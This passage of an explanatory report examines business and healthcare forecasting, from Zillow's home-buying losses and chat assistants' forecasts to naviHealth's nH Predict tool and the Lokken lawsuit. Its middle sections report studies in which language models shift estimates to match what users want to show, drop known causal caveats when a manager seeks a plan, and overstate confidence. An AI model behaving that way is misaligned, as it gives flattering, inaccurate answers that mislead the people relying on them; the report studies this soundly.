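Gudigantala and Mehrotra point out that Zillow's competitors faced the same housing market without similar losses. This suggests that unpredictable prices were not the only cause, but those competitors also had more experience and perhaps better models. Besides its pricing problems, Zillow struggled to get homes renovated. Contractors were scarce in 2021, and when the company cut its renovation budgets, many gave its homes lower priority or stopped working for it, which delayed sales further.

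The case study doesn't break down the loss, home by home, into the model's errors, the extra amounts that managers added and the cost of delays, so we can't tell exactly how much each cause contributed. Shareholders sued, alleging that executives had concealed the problems. When Barton announced the closure, he also said that Zillow would lay off about a quarter of its workforce. Most of those employees presumably had no say over the algorithm or the growth target.

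## How chat assistants present business forecasts

Zillow at least knew how far its estimates usually fell from sale prices. A manager who asks a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude a business question rarely knows how far off its forecasts usually are. She might ask what will happen if her firm raises its prices by 5%, starts selling in Spain, or cuts its customer support team from nine people to six. Within a minute, the assistant gives her a percentage, a range and several sensible reasons. The answer may be good, since the best AI systems forecast public events about as well as experts do, but nobody in her firm has checked how the assistant's earlier business forecasts turned out.

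### Where the figures come from

A chat assistant runs on a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then train it further to give replies that people find useful. When a manager asks how a price rise will affect sales, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats. If the reply contains "sales will fall by 8%", the model and software produced the 8 in the same way as the words around it.

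*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody explicitly programs these models for numerical work. The models approximate it from patterns in their training text, which includes a lot of mistaken human reasoning about money.

Current assistants can also search the web or run a program, so a figure may come from a real calculation. For example, if a 5% price rise reduces unit sales by 3%, revenue goes up by about 1.9%, because 1.05 × 0.97 = 1.0185. If unit sales fall by 8%, revenue goes down by 3.4%. Revenue stays the same when they fall by about 4.8%. The arithmetic is exact, but it depends on an estimate of how customers will respond. The assistant may have taken that estimate from the firm's own records, a study of another industry, or whatever figure usually appears in text of this kind.

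The reasons a chat assistant gives for a forecast are also generated text. Even when they accurately describe the forecast's basis, that basis can be poor. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to explain 438 forecasts of the American stock market. Its main reason was that recent returns had been positive and the momentum might continue. Statistical analysis confirmed that recent returns drove the forecasts, but those returns did not predict how the market performed over the next six months.

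A manager can ask the assistant how sure it is, but the answer may not show how accurate the forecast is. When GPT-4o ranked shares, it gave its rankings an average confidence of 73%, and Chen and colleagues found that using this confidence did not make the forecasts more accurate. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found self-reported confidence useful in general, but equivalent ways of asking for it could change the score for the same answer. Repeated answers could also agree confidently on the same error, so a manager who asks three times and gets a forecast of 8% each time may have learned little about whether it is right.

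A model is not necessarily more cautious when it expresses its confidence as a number instead of in words. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model faced situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words and in 80% when it gave a numerical score.

### Trends, optimism and narrow ranges

Chen and colleagues tested forecasts of share returns, which can soon be checked against the actual results. In the main experiment, they gave GPT-4o the returns of ten unnamed shares over twelve weeks and asked it to rank the shares by their likely return in the following week. They repeated this for 1,283 contests that people had already entered on the website Forcerank. Leaving out the names made it harder for the model to recall the actual returns.

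Both the people and GPT-4o favoured shares that had recently gone up. In GPT-4o's rankings, the latest week counted more than ten times as much as the week before it, compared with about three times for the people. But shares that did well one week tended to do slightly worse the next, so the part of GPT-4o's forecasts that extended the trend pointed in the wrong direction.

Managers seldom ask about weekly share returns, but two further tests suggest that GPT-4o extends trends in other data too. It did so in much the same way when the same numbers were relabelled as quarterly changes in cash flow. The second test used simulated monthly market returns with different degrees of persistence. At one extreme, a good month was usually followed by another good month, and at the other it was usually followed by a bad one. The weight on the latest month was 6.6 in the first case and 5.9 in the second,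 so the model barely distinguished between them. A wholesaler whose customers stock up one month and buy little the next could easily get a forecast of growth from such a model just before sales drop.

To test optimism and uncertainty, the researchers gave GPT-4o up to ten years of a share's monthly returns and asked for three figures: the expected return next month, a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. Across 485 usable answers, the expected return averaged 2.0%, compared with 1.38% in the data supplied and 1.12% in the actual returns that followed. Chance could explain the gap between forecasts and outcomes in this sample (p = 0.11), but the gap was highly significant in an earlier run with 10,000 prompts.

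The range between the low and high figures should have contained 80% of returns, but it contained only 69.3%. Most of the misses were on the high side, with 19.3% of returns above the range and 11.4% below it. The shop in the first section orders at the 80th percentile of demand, so it would run out too often if the top of its forecast range were also too low.

Finance chiefs have done much worse than the model. Chen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which market returns fell inside finance chiefs' 80% ranges only 36% of the time, although forecasting the market is a different task from forecasting single shares. But a very simple method beat the model. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past returns would have contained 78.0% of the outcomes.

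Better instructions helped only a little. Telling GPT-4o to avoid human biases hardly changed its market forecasts. Giving it a summary of research on trend-following reduced the weight on the latest month by about a third, from 9.17 to 6.21, but a manager would have to know about the bias before adding such a summary. None of the four instructions tested removed the optimism about shares or corrected the low upper limit.

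Most of these results come from GPT-4o alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-preview extended trends in a similar way, but they were tested only on the direction of the whole market. These models are now old, but *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found the same excessive weight on recent returns in Qwen3-32B, a somewhat newer open model.

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the much newer GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3, which could look up prices and news before making a forecast. They were still too optimistic, predicting gains in about 70% of cases when only 51% of the shares rose. Their predicted price moves were also too small, typically around 40% of the size of the real ones.

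The three models got the direction right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple rule that followed the trend. That comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because the researchers kept only cases in which the evidence available at the time supported what later happened. In the most recent test period, the trend rule scored better overall than any of the three models, so following a trend isn't always a mistake. Guo and colleagues did not ask for ranges, so we don't know from their study whether newer models still make them too narrow.

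The manager may get a more accurate forecast by giving the assistant better information. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that share recommendations were only weakly informative when people used simple conversational prompts, and that adding companies' regulatory filings made the forecasts more accurate. She could similarly provide her firm's record of earlier price rises. However, earlier research summarised in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) found that leading models write coherent business strategies but have trouble accounting for how competitors will respond. The number of customers she loses may depend mostly on whether her competitors raise their prices too.

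### How the question changes the forecast

The probabilities of success and failure should add up to 100%. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the two probabilities separately in 60 scenarios, such as a person taking an exam or starting a business. The two answers added up to more than 100% on average for 14 of the models, including GPT-5.4, at about 110%. They added up to less than 100% for the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

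Cho and Koshiyama add a model's probability of success to its probability of failure, and call a total above 100% optimism and a total below it pessimism. These labels are questionable because their score is that total minus 100, so a model that puts success at 60% and failure at 50% gets the same score as one that puts success at 50% and failure at 60%. The test does show that the two answers are inconsistent. If the manager asks how likely the Spanish launch is to succeed, and her finance director asks how likely it is to fail, both may get a probability that is too high.

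The inconsistency disappeared when the scenario included a base rate, such as the share of applicants who are accepted, so a manager who knows how many comparable launches have succeeded should include that figure. Changing one added sentence from unfavourable to favourable, for instance from saying that a founder had no experience to saying that they had ten years, also moved the estimates by about 20 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet. Some of that movement was right because experience is relevant, but the test can't show how much.

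An assistant may also change its estimate to suit what the user hopes to find. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, created artificial data on hospital prices in which a merger raised prices by an average of 4.17% by the end of the period. They gave the data to 14 models with one of three requests. One neutrally asked for the effect of the merger. The other two began with "I want to show that" and ended with either the claim that hospitals raised prices or the claim that they did not.

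GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate models when the request was neutral, but their estimates dropped sharply when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. The overall pattern was the same when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops and the prices as revenue.

Allen and Peterson argue that an assistant can present a case sympathetically without changing the estimate. This is their answer to the objection that "I want to show" is a request for advocacy and the models did as they were told. Their answer seems right, at least for a manager who intends to act on the number. If she asks for help showing the board that a price rise will be profitable, she may get a lower forecast of lost customers than if she had asked a neutral question, and she won't see the difference unless she asks both.

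Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, found a similar problem with cause and effect. He gave four models six sets of figures about companies that had adopted AI, sometimes asking them to examine the figures academically and sometimes to advise on a management decision. In one set, labour costs were on average 15% lower at companies using AI. This doesn't show that AI reduced the costs, because those companies may have differed from the others in size or industry.

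The models named a specific reason for doubt, or a test that would be needed, in 92% to 100% of answers to the academic request and 7% to 18% of answers to the management request. None of the 40 answers did so in the labour-cost case, where the manager wanted to propose cuts. Okumura then added the sentence "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The share of cautious answers rose to 73% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and to at least 93% for the other three models.

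The academic request also mentioned causal relationships, so that hint may explain part of the gap. All six cases concerned AI adoption, and one of the tested models scored the answers, although Okumura agreed with 90% of its scores in a sample of 50. Still, the models could evidently recognise the problem and usually left it out when a manager wanted a plan. They left it out much less often in the one case where the manager asked an open question, "How should we judge this?", with 34 of 40 answers being cautious.

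### What makes people rely on an answer

A clear and assured report is a much weaker sign of competence when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a human adviser, who usually needs some knowledge to write one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that models can state false information as fluently and confidently as true information, which leads people to confuse polish with reliability. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises research in which models favoured being helpful and decisive over expressing uncertainty.

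Written explanations can make people rely more on AI predictions without improving their decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 320 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw its written explanation. The explanations led people to follow both right and wrong predictions more often, and people's accuracy stayed about the same.

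In another experiment, reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the AI's stated certainty had a small effect on people's confidence in their own decisions. Their confidence averaged about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explanations made no difference to their confidence.

Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" can help people reject an AI's errors if they are in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers hedged only the AI contributions they knew were wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct ones hardly changed. But a real assistant doesn't have that information about its answers in advance. When the system in the study placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, some were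 misplaced and lowered people's confidence that those contributions were correct.

Other ways of displaying uncertainty have backfired. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at detecting its errors. Marking uncertain relations within the answer led people to click on fewer links and do fewer web searches. They may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking. A manager who sees a forecast range could likewise assume that the assistant has already dealt with the uncertainty.

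Visible errors reduce reliance, though perhaps not enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing at one, three or five of them. Participants could then bid to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

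If the tool kept failing at the rates participants had seen, a chance to use it would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents to the three groups. Its value fell by 20 cents between the group that saw the fewest failures and the group that saw the most, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants bid too little for a good tool and adjusted too little as it got worse. The comparison is rough because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could. Even so, they had a clear summary of its failures, whereas the manager will learn only months later how many customers left after the price rise and may never learn how many would have left anyway.

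Most users don't visibly question what chat assistants tell them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed about 369,000 exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. The assistants referred to an outside authority, such as research or experts, in 31.9% of these answers but included a written web address in only 1.33%. Some users probably checked elsewhere, which the transcripts would not show. The conversations date from 2025 or earlier, and assistants that search the web may now provide more links.

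### Effects on people the question leaves out

In the question about the support team, the manager mentions neither the three people who would lose their jobs nor the six who would take over their work. An assistant could answer by discussing only savings and response times. To measure how often this happens, researchers could ask assistants for such forecasts many times and count the answers that mention effects on staff, customers or the local community. The studies below are similar to this experiment but not the same, so they support only tentative conclusions.

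MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which MBA students imagined managing delivery drivers for Amazon. The drivers were switching off an app that monitored their driving because they found it invasive, stressful and sometimes unfair. Some students had to consult ChatGPT before proposing solutions, while others relied on their own experience. The ChatGPT group was about twice as likely to propose more control, such as punishing drivers or adding cameras. The other group more often suggested listening to the drivers, negotiating with them or reconsidering their workload.

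Even when ChatGPT suggested more humane solutions, the students who used it proposed more control than the comparison group, so its leaving the drivers out can't be the whole explanation. The researchers think that using the technology puts people in a detached, analytical frame of mind. That is possible, but the students may also have picked the suggestions that looked easiest to carry out. In either case, a manager can read an answer that mentions workers' interests and give them no weight. Because the case described the drivers' stress, the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT would have raised it unprompted.

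*A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that models' answers to questions about sustainability changed considerably with the company culture described to them. If an assistant also adapts to the culture it finds in a firm's documents, it may be least likely to raise social and cultural effects at firms that have never given them much thought. The study asked about sustainability directly, however, so it doesn't show whether assistants leave out such effects when nobody asks about them.

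### What developers want their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and these cover most of the problems above. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, states that the model should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should also volunteer information that the user would probably want, unless other considerations outweigh this, and protect people's ability to reason for themselves and reach their own conclusions. The constitution also states that Claude should avoid moralising when nobody has asked for ethical guidance.

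OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, has similar rules. Models should express uncertainty when it ought to affect what the user does, especially when the stakes are high. They should point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, but leave the decision to the user and avoid preaching. The companies' rules describe how they want models to behave, and actual behavior can fall well short. In Okumura's management answers, Claude and GPT models usually left out an obvious reason for doubt.

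Neither document gives a manager's assistant an exact rule for mentioning the support team. One could object that the assistant should not mention the team at all. The manager knows that job cuts hurt people and may already be worrying about it, so a paragraph on compassion from software would be condescending. Millions of people use the same few assistants, so such paragraphs would also spread one company's moral views widely. And if every answer about costs ended with a reminder about staff, she would soon stop reading the reminders.

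This is a good argument against moral commentary but a much weaker one against relevant facts. Suppose the nine people in the support team each answer 40 calls a day. If the team is cut to six and the number of calls stays the same, each person would have to answer 60. The manager needs that figure even if she cares only about money, because overworked staff may leave and callers may give up. She also learns something from it about how the cut would affect the remaining six people's working days. The assistant can include the figure in the forecast without giving an opinion on whether she should make the cut.

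The worry about repetition is harder to answer, and the experiment with the delivery drivers gives it some support. A general reminder to consider the impact on employees would probably do little good after the first few times. A specific consequence is harder to skip, because it differs from one decision to the next and the manager may not have thought of it. She can also add a question to her prompt about who else the decision would affect and how. In Okumura's experiment, one added sentence restored most of the missing caution about cause and effect, but nobody has tested whether it would work as well here.

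## nH Predict: a forecast of recovery time that became a staff target

naviHealth, an American company that manages patients' care for health insurers, used software called nH Predict to forecast how long older patients would stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The company assessed its case managers partly by how closely actual stays matched the forecasts, so they were less free to ignore a forecast than a manager who asks a chat assistant for one.

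The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. These insurers must cover nearly everything that traditional Medicare covers. The government pays them a set amount for each member, so they keep more money when members use less care. Nursing-home rehabilitation is an obvious place to save. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), an average stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, while 30 days of nursing and therapy visits at home cost about $1,907.

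UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020. It renamed the company Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Most documents still use the old name. naviHealth has also worked for other insurers, including Humana.

### From a patient's details to a payment decision

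In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT published an investigation of nH Predict, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces it. UnitedHealth Group gave its own account in a court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The two accounts agree on most of the steps but disagree about how much the forecast matters in the final step.

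A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, and answers questions about what the patient can do, such as how much trouble they have eating with a spoon and how much help they need to get to the toilet. The software searches a database of about six million past patients for similar people and uses their records to estimate how long the patient will stay, how much therapy they will need and what help they will need at home. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated a stay of 17 days. naviHealth has not disclosed exactly where its data came from or how it groups patients.

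The case manager uses the expected stay to help decide when to review the patient's progress. At each review she collects records from the nursing home, then either approves more days or refers the case to a naviHealth physician. She can't deny payment herself. If the physician does, the patient receives a notice that payment will end, and can appeal to an outside contractor that works for Medicare. In early 2026 the company had about 1,500 case managers working on continuing stays and about 122 physicians.

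Huberty (2023), in *Testimony for the Health, Education, Labor & Pensions Subcommittee*, described what happened to Jim, who was 81. He entered hospital with pneumonia after catching Covid during chemotherapy. His doctors and therapists recommended 30 days of daily therapy in a nursing home, but nH Predict estimated 14.2 to 17.8 days. On day 16 he learned that payment would stop two days later. His medical records showed that he couldn't swallow safely by himself and needed at least one person to help him out of bed. They also included the words "Currently not safe to return home with wife." He went home on day 25 because he was afraid of the bill. His family appealed twice and eventually won.

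Huberty, a lawyer who represents older patients for free, chose Jim's case to make a point, so we can't infer from it how common such cases are.

### How the estimate became a target

Internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman show that in 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had forecast. In 2023 it lowered this to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If ten patients were forecast to need 100 days in total, they could stay about 101. If one of them needed five extra days, the other nine had to stay about four days less in total than forecast.

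The 2023 target also counted "short stays", which included patients who quickly went back to hospital. Suppose one of the ten patients was allotted 10 days and returned to hospital after three. That would free seven days for the others, so the relapse would presumably help the case manager meet her target.

A margin of 1% is also small compared with the chance variation in patients' stays. As an invented example, suppose nH Predict is right on average, but individual stays vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 5 days. For ten unrelated patients allotted 100 days in total, the standard deviation of the total is 5 × √10, or about 16 days. A case manager who let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary would exceed the 101-day limit almost half the time. With 300 patients and 3,000 allotted days, the standard deviation would be about 87 days and the margin 30 days, so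 she would still miss the target about 36% of the time.

Luck would hardly matter across the whole company. With 100,000 patients, a gap of 1% would almost certainly mean that something had changed, and it would be reasonable to ask what. A spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the company used its 1% target in roughly this way. The spokesperson said that the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors looked for the reasons when it was missed. But the target also appeared in one case manager's written goals for the year, and a staff presentation showed how case managers did against it each month.

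Former case managers said they could lose their jobs for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her goals, including this target, and for filing paperwork late. One of her patients, a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery, could not climb the stairs in his home by his predicted discharge date. Lynch said a manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom. She also said Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay for him, so the decision may have been harsh but within the rules.

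Other staff complained in 2021 that physicians had ended payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one of these physicians wasn't necessarily reading everything the case managers wrote. The company told Ross and Herman that it was unaware of these complaints and that it trained physicians to read all the documents in a case.

These accounts come from a few people, most of them anonymous and some with reason to resent the company. But the documents support them on the main point, and the company has not denied that the target existed. Several former employees thought nH Predict was useful and objected only to how managers applied it. The pressure they described resembles that in the laboratory experiment where people followed an AI's advice because they expected smaller bonuses if they didn't.

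UnitedHealth Group denies that the tool or the target determines anyone's coverage. It says that only physicians issue denials, and that they assess each patient against Medicare's criteria "without relying on nH Predict". Even if this is true, the forecast still affects when someone considers ending payment. A patient forecast to stay 12 days will probably be reviewed sooner than an equally ill patient forecast to stay 25, and each review is another chance for a mistake.

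Winning an appeal didn't end the reviews. One former case manager told Ross and Herman that her supervisor wanted new medical records as soon as a patient won, and that another denial nearly always followed. Gloria Bent won two appeals for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, and lost the third. A patient with a 90% chance of winning each appeal has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of winning three in a row. The company said that repeated denials can have good reasons. For example, a patient may have been waiting for a wheelchair ramp that is now in place.

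### Why length of stay is a poor proxy for need

nH Predict's forecast of a stay has a target variable of days spent in a nursing home. Medicare's test is whether the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day, of a kind that in practice only a nursing facility can provide. The patient doesn't have to be improving, because care that maintains his condition can also qualify.

Past patients' stays depended on more than this need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that "length of stay is not some biological variable". It also depends on whether patients have family to help them, can get around their homes and can afford to stay. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate subcommittee that patients may choose care at home because they have to pay part of the cost of a nursing home after day 20. Jim's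 stay would go into a database as 25 days, although his doctors wanted him to stay 30 and he left because of money.

Some past stays were also too long. For decades, nursing homes made large profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and they sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care or care they never provided. Tom Scully, a former head of Medicare who founded naviHealth, said many patients stayed for 20 days because the rules allowed it. Most people would prefer to recover at home, where they are also less likely to catch an infection. The Senate report cites research in which Medicare Advantage patients received less of this kind of care and did as well or better; for example, they were less likely to return to hospital. However, most such comparisons use data from 2018 or earlier.

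This is a serious reply to naviHealth's critics. An insurer that pays for every day a nursing home requests will waste money and keep some people away from home needlessly. But an average of past stays doesn't show which days were wasted. If the expected stay is 17 days, a patient who is ready to leave on day 9 could stay eight days too long, and a patient who needs 30 days could lose 13. Employees of Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, reported in 2022 that it had saved an average of more than 20% per episode of care, but the savings could be just as large if patients had needed the days that were cut.

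### How ending payment makes the forecast look accurate

When an insurer stops paying near the predicted day, many patients leave near the predicted day, so the forecast is partly self-fulfilling.

Suppose a hypothetical group of patients look identical to the software, but half need 10 days of care and half need 30. At first they all stay as long as they need. The average stay is 20 days, so the software forecasts 20 and is wrong by 10 days for every patient. Then the insurer starts ending payment on the predicted day, and everyone who is still there goes home. Each year, the software's owner updates the forecast to the previous year's average stay.

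| Year | Forecast | Stay of patients who need 10 days | Stay of patients who need 30 days | Average error | Days of needed care missed by the slower half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 17.5 |

In the first year the average error halves, although the software is the same and nobody recovers faster. The forecast is now exactly right for the slower patients because it determines when they leave. The shortened stays then enter the records and lower the next forecast. If this continues, the forecast will approach 10 days and the error will approach zero, while half the patients each miss almost 20 days of care they need.

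The example simplifies what happened at naviHealth, where physicians could approve more days, some patients paid for extra days themselves, and others appealed. According to a supervisor's figures, appeals added tens of thousands of days to stays in the first several months of 2023. The forecast would fall each year only if the company added shortened stays to its database without correcting for them. The company has said that the database includes other Medicare Advantage members, but not how it treats stays that ended because payment stopped. The improvement in the example's first year doesn't depend on any updating of the database.

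A comparison of predicted and actual stays would therefore be weak evidence that nH Predict works. By 2023 naviHealth had not published such a comparison, and it could not cite a peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy. A better test would use patients whose coverage did not depend on the forecast, such as people in traditional Medicare. It would also need to record what happened to them after they left, including falls and returns to hospital.

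### Findings of the Senate staff and the inspector general

The subcommittee's majority staff wrote the Senate report after reviewing more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. They looked mainly at prior authorisation, in which a patient needs the insurer's approval before care begins. In 2019, UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay. That rate rose to 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, its denial rate rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%.

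The report describes 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare. That fits the suspicion that naviHealth caused the rise, but UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth started some of this work in July 2019, which makes the timing less clear. The staff concluded that insurers were putting financial gain ahead of medical need. They did not claim to have shown that algorithms were responsible, and wrote that the figures were troubling whether technology or human discretion caused them.

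They also found a 2022 presentation in which a case manager used nH Predict to determine the best place for a hospital patient to go next. UnitedHealthcare replied that the tool did not make admission decisions and that the presentation was wrong if it suggested otherwise.

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, who audits Medicare, published two reports in June 2026 using data from June 2024. One of them, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, covers requests to 19 insurers for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The insurers and their contractors denied 12% of the requests. Patients, their nursing homes or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

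naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that the three largest insurers denied requests for two more intensive kinds of facility, long-term acute care hospitals and rehabilitation hospitals, more often than most of their competitors did. Becker's puts naviHealth's denial rates at 73% for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for rehabilitation hospitals.

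These findings describe naviHealth's decisions, but they may not show the effect of nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group says it does not use the tool for either of the more intensive kinds of facility, and that case managers stopped using it for all admission requests in May 2023. If so, naviHealth's high denial rates in June 2024 had some other cause. The reports also don't cover when to stop paying for a patient who is already in a nursing home, the decision that nH Predict's forecast most obviously affects.

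Insurers' representatives objected to the reports (MedCity News, 2026). Better Medicare Alliance, an advocacy group, said the data were out of date because health plans had since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorisations, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage. AHIP, which represents insurers, said the reports did not account for wide differences in the cost and quality of nursing homes. Better Medicare Alliance may well be right about current denial rates, but neither objection explains why insurers reversed nearly every nursing-home denial that somebody appealed.

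Better data on how stays end may yet become public. In mid-2026 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to the three large insurers. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, published by the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, includes the letter to Humana. In it, the senators ask how many patients received a notice ending payment, how long they had stayed, how many appealed and won, and how soon those who won received another notice. The answers would be a good test of what the former case managers said.

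### The claim of a 90% error rate

Accounts of the lawsuit against UnitedHealth often repeat a claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The claim is based on the denials that patients appeal. Patients reportedly appeal only about 0.2% of denials and win about 90% of those appeals.

Suppose both figures are correct and there are 100,000 denials. Patients appeal 200 of them and win 180. Nobody outside the company examines the other 99,800. Those 180 known errors are 0.18% of all denials. The true error rate could be that low if every unexamined denial was right, or as high as 99.98% if every one was wrong.

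Appealed denials are a poor guide to the rest because patients don't appeal at random. Those with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would mean that the denials nobody appealed contain a smaller share of errors. But very ill people without relatives to help them may have strong cases and never appeal. Huberty thought Jim could not have managed the process by himself from his bed.

Other figures on appeals are very different:

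| Figures | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals won | Denials known to be reversed, as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim about nH Predict | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% |
| An earlier federal estimate that Huberty quoted | 1% | 75% | 0.75% |
| HHS OIG on nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% |

The last row is the most damaging to the insurers, although it gets less attention than the 90% claim. It shows that insurers reversed at least 17% of all their denials for nursing-facility admission. Some reversals may have followed new information from the patient's doctors, so the first decision was not necessarily careless. Still, the inspector general concluded that insurers had at first denied some patients care they needed.

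None of these figures measures errors in nH Predict's forecasts. A forecast that a group of patients will stay 17 days on average could be accurate, and ending payment on day 17 could still be wrong for many of them.

To find the error rate of denials, someone has to check a sample of all denials, not just those appealed. The inspector general did this in 2022 for requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019. According to the Senate report, 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules and should have been approved. That figure covers many insurers and kinds of care. A similar check of naviHealth's decisions to end stays would be much more informative than its record on appeal.

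### Medicare's rules and the Lokken lawsuit

Medicare's rules allow insurers to use forecasts like nH Predict's, but not to decide a case on the forecast alone. In 1987 a federal judge ruled in *Fox v. Bowen* that nursing-home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for daily physical therapy, and that the government could not let blanket rules with no basis in law replace that assessment.

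The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) applied a similar principle to software in rules that took effect in 2024. Insurers must decide whether care is necessary based on the specific patient's circumstances, not on an algorithm that doesn't account for them. CMS told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need to stay, but may not end care based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

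The word "alone" leaves open how much a prediction may influence a human reviewer. A physician who knows the predicted date, and whose colleagues have a target to meet, may reassess the patient and find a reason to stop payment that she would not otherwise have found. The Senate staff recommended that CMS extend its rules to prevent predictive technology from unduly influencing human reviewers. The evidence from child protection, discussed later, helps show whether human review works in general.

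The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth in November 2023, and other patients joined the suit. The case is named after one of those two patients, Gene Lokken. The plaintiffs allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny care, but no court has found that they did.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs continue with their contract claims because UnitedHealthcare's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. If the company let software decide instead, it would have broken that promise however accurate the forecasts were.

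The companies had to disclose many internal documents under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March. These include documents about:

- what nH Predict's developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions
- how much UnitedHealth expected to save on this kind of care by buying naviHealth
- how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about care
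- what UnitedHealth's internal AI review board said about the tool

The court did not require the companies to hand over the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind nH Predict. So the plaintiffs may learn a lot about how managers wanted staff to use the forecasts but have little chance to test the forecasts. The order states only that the documents are relevant. It leaves whether nH Predict determines coverage for later in the case.

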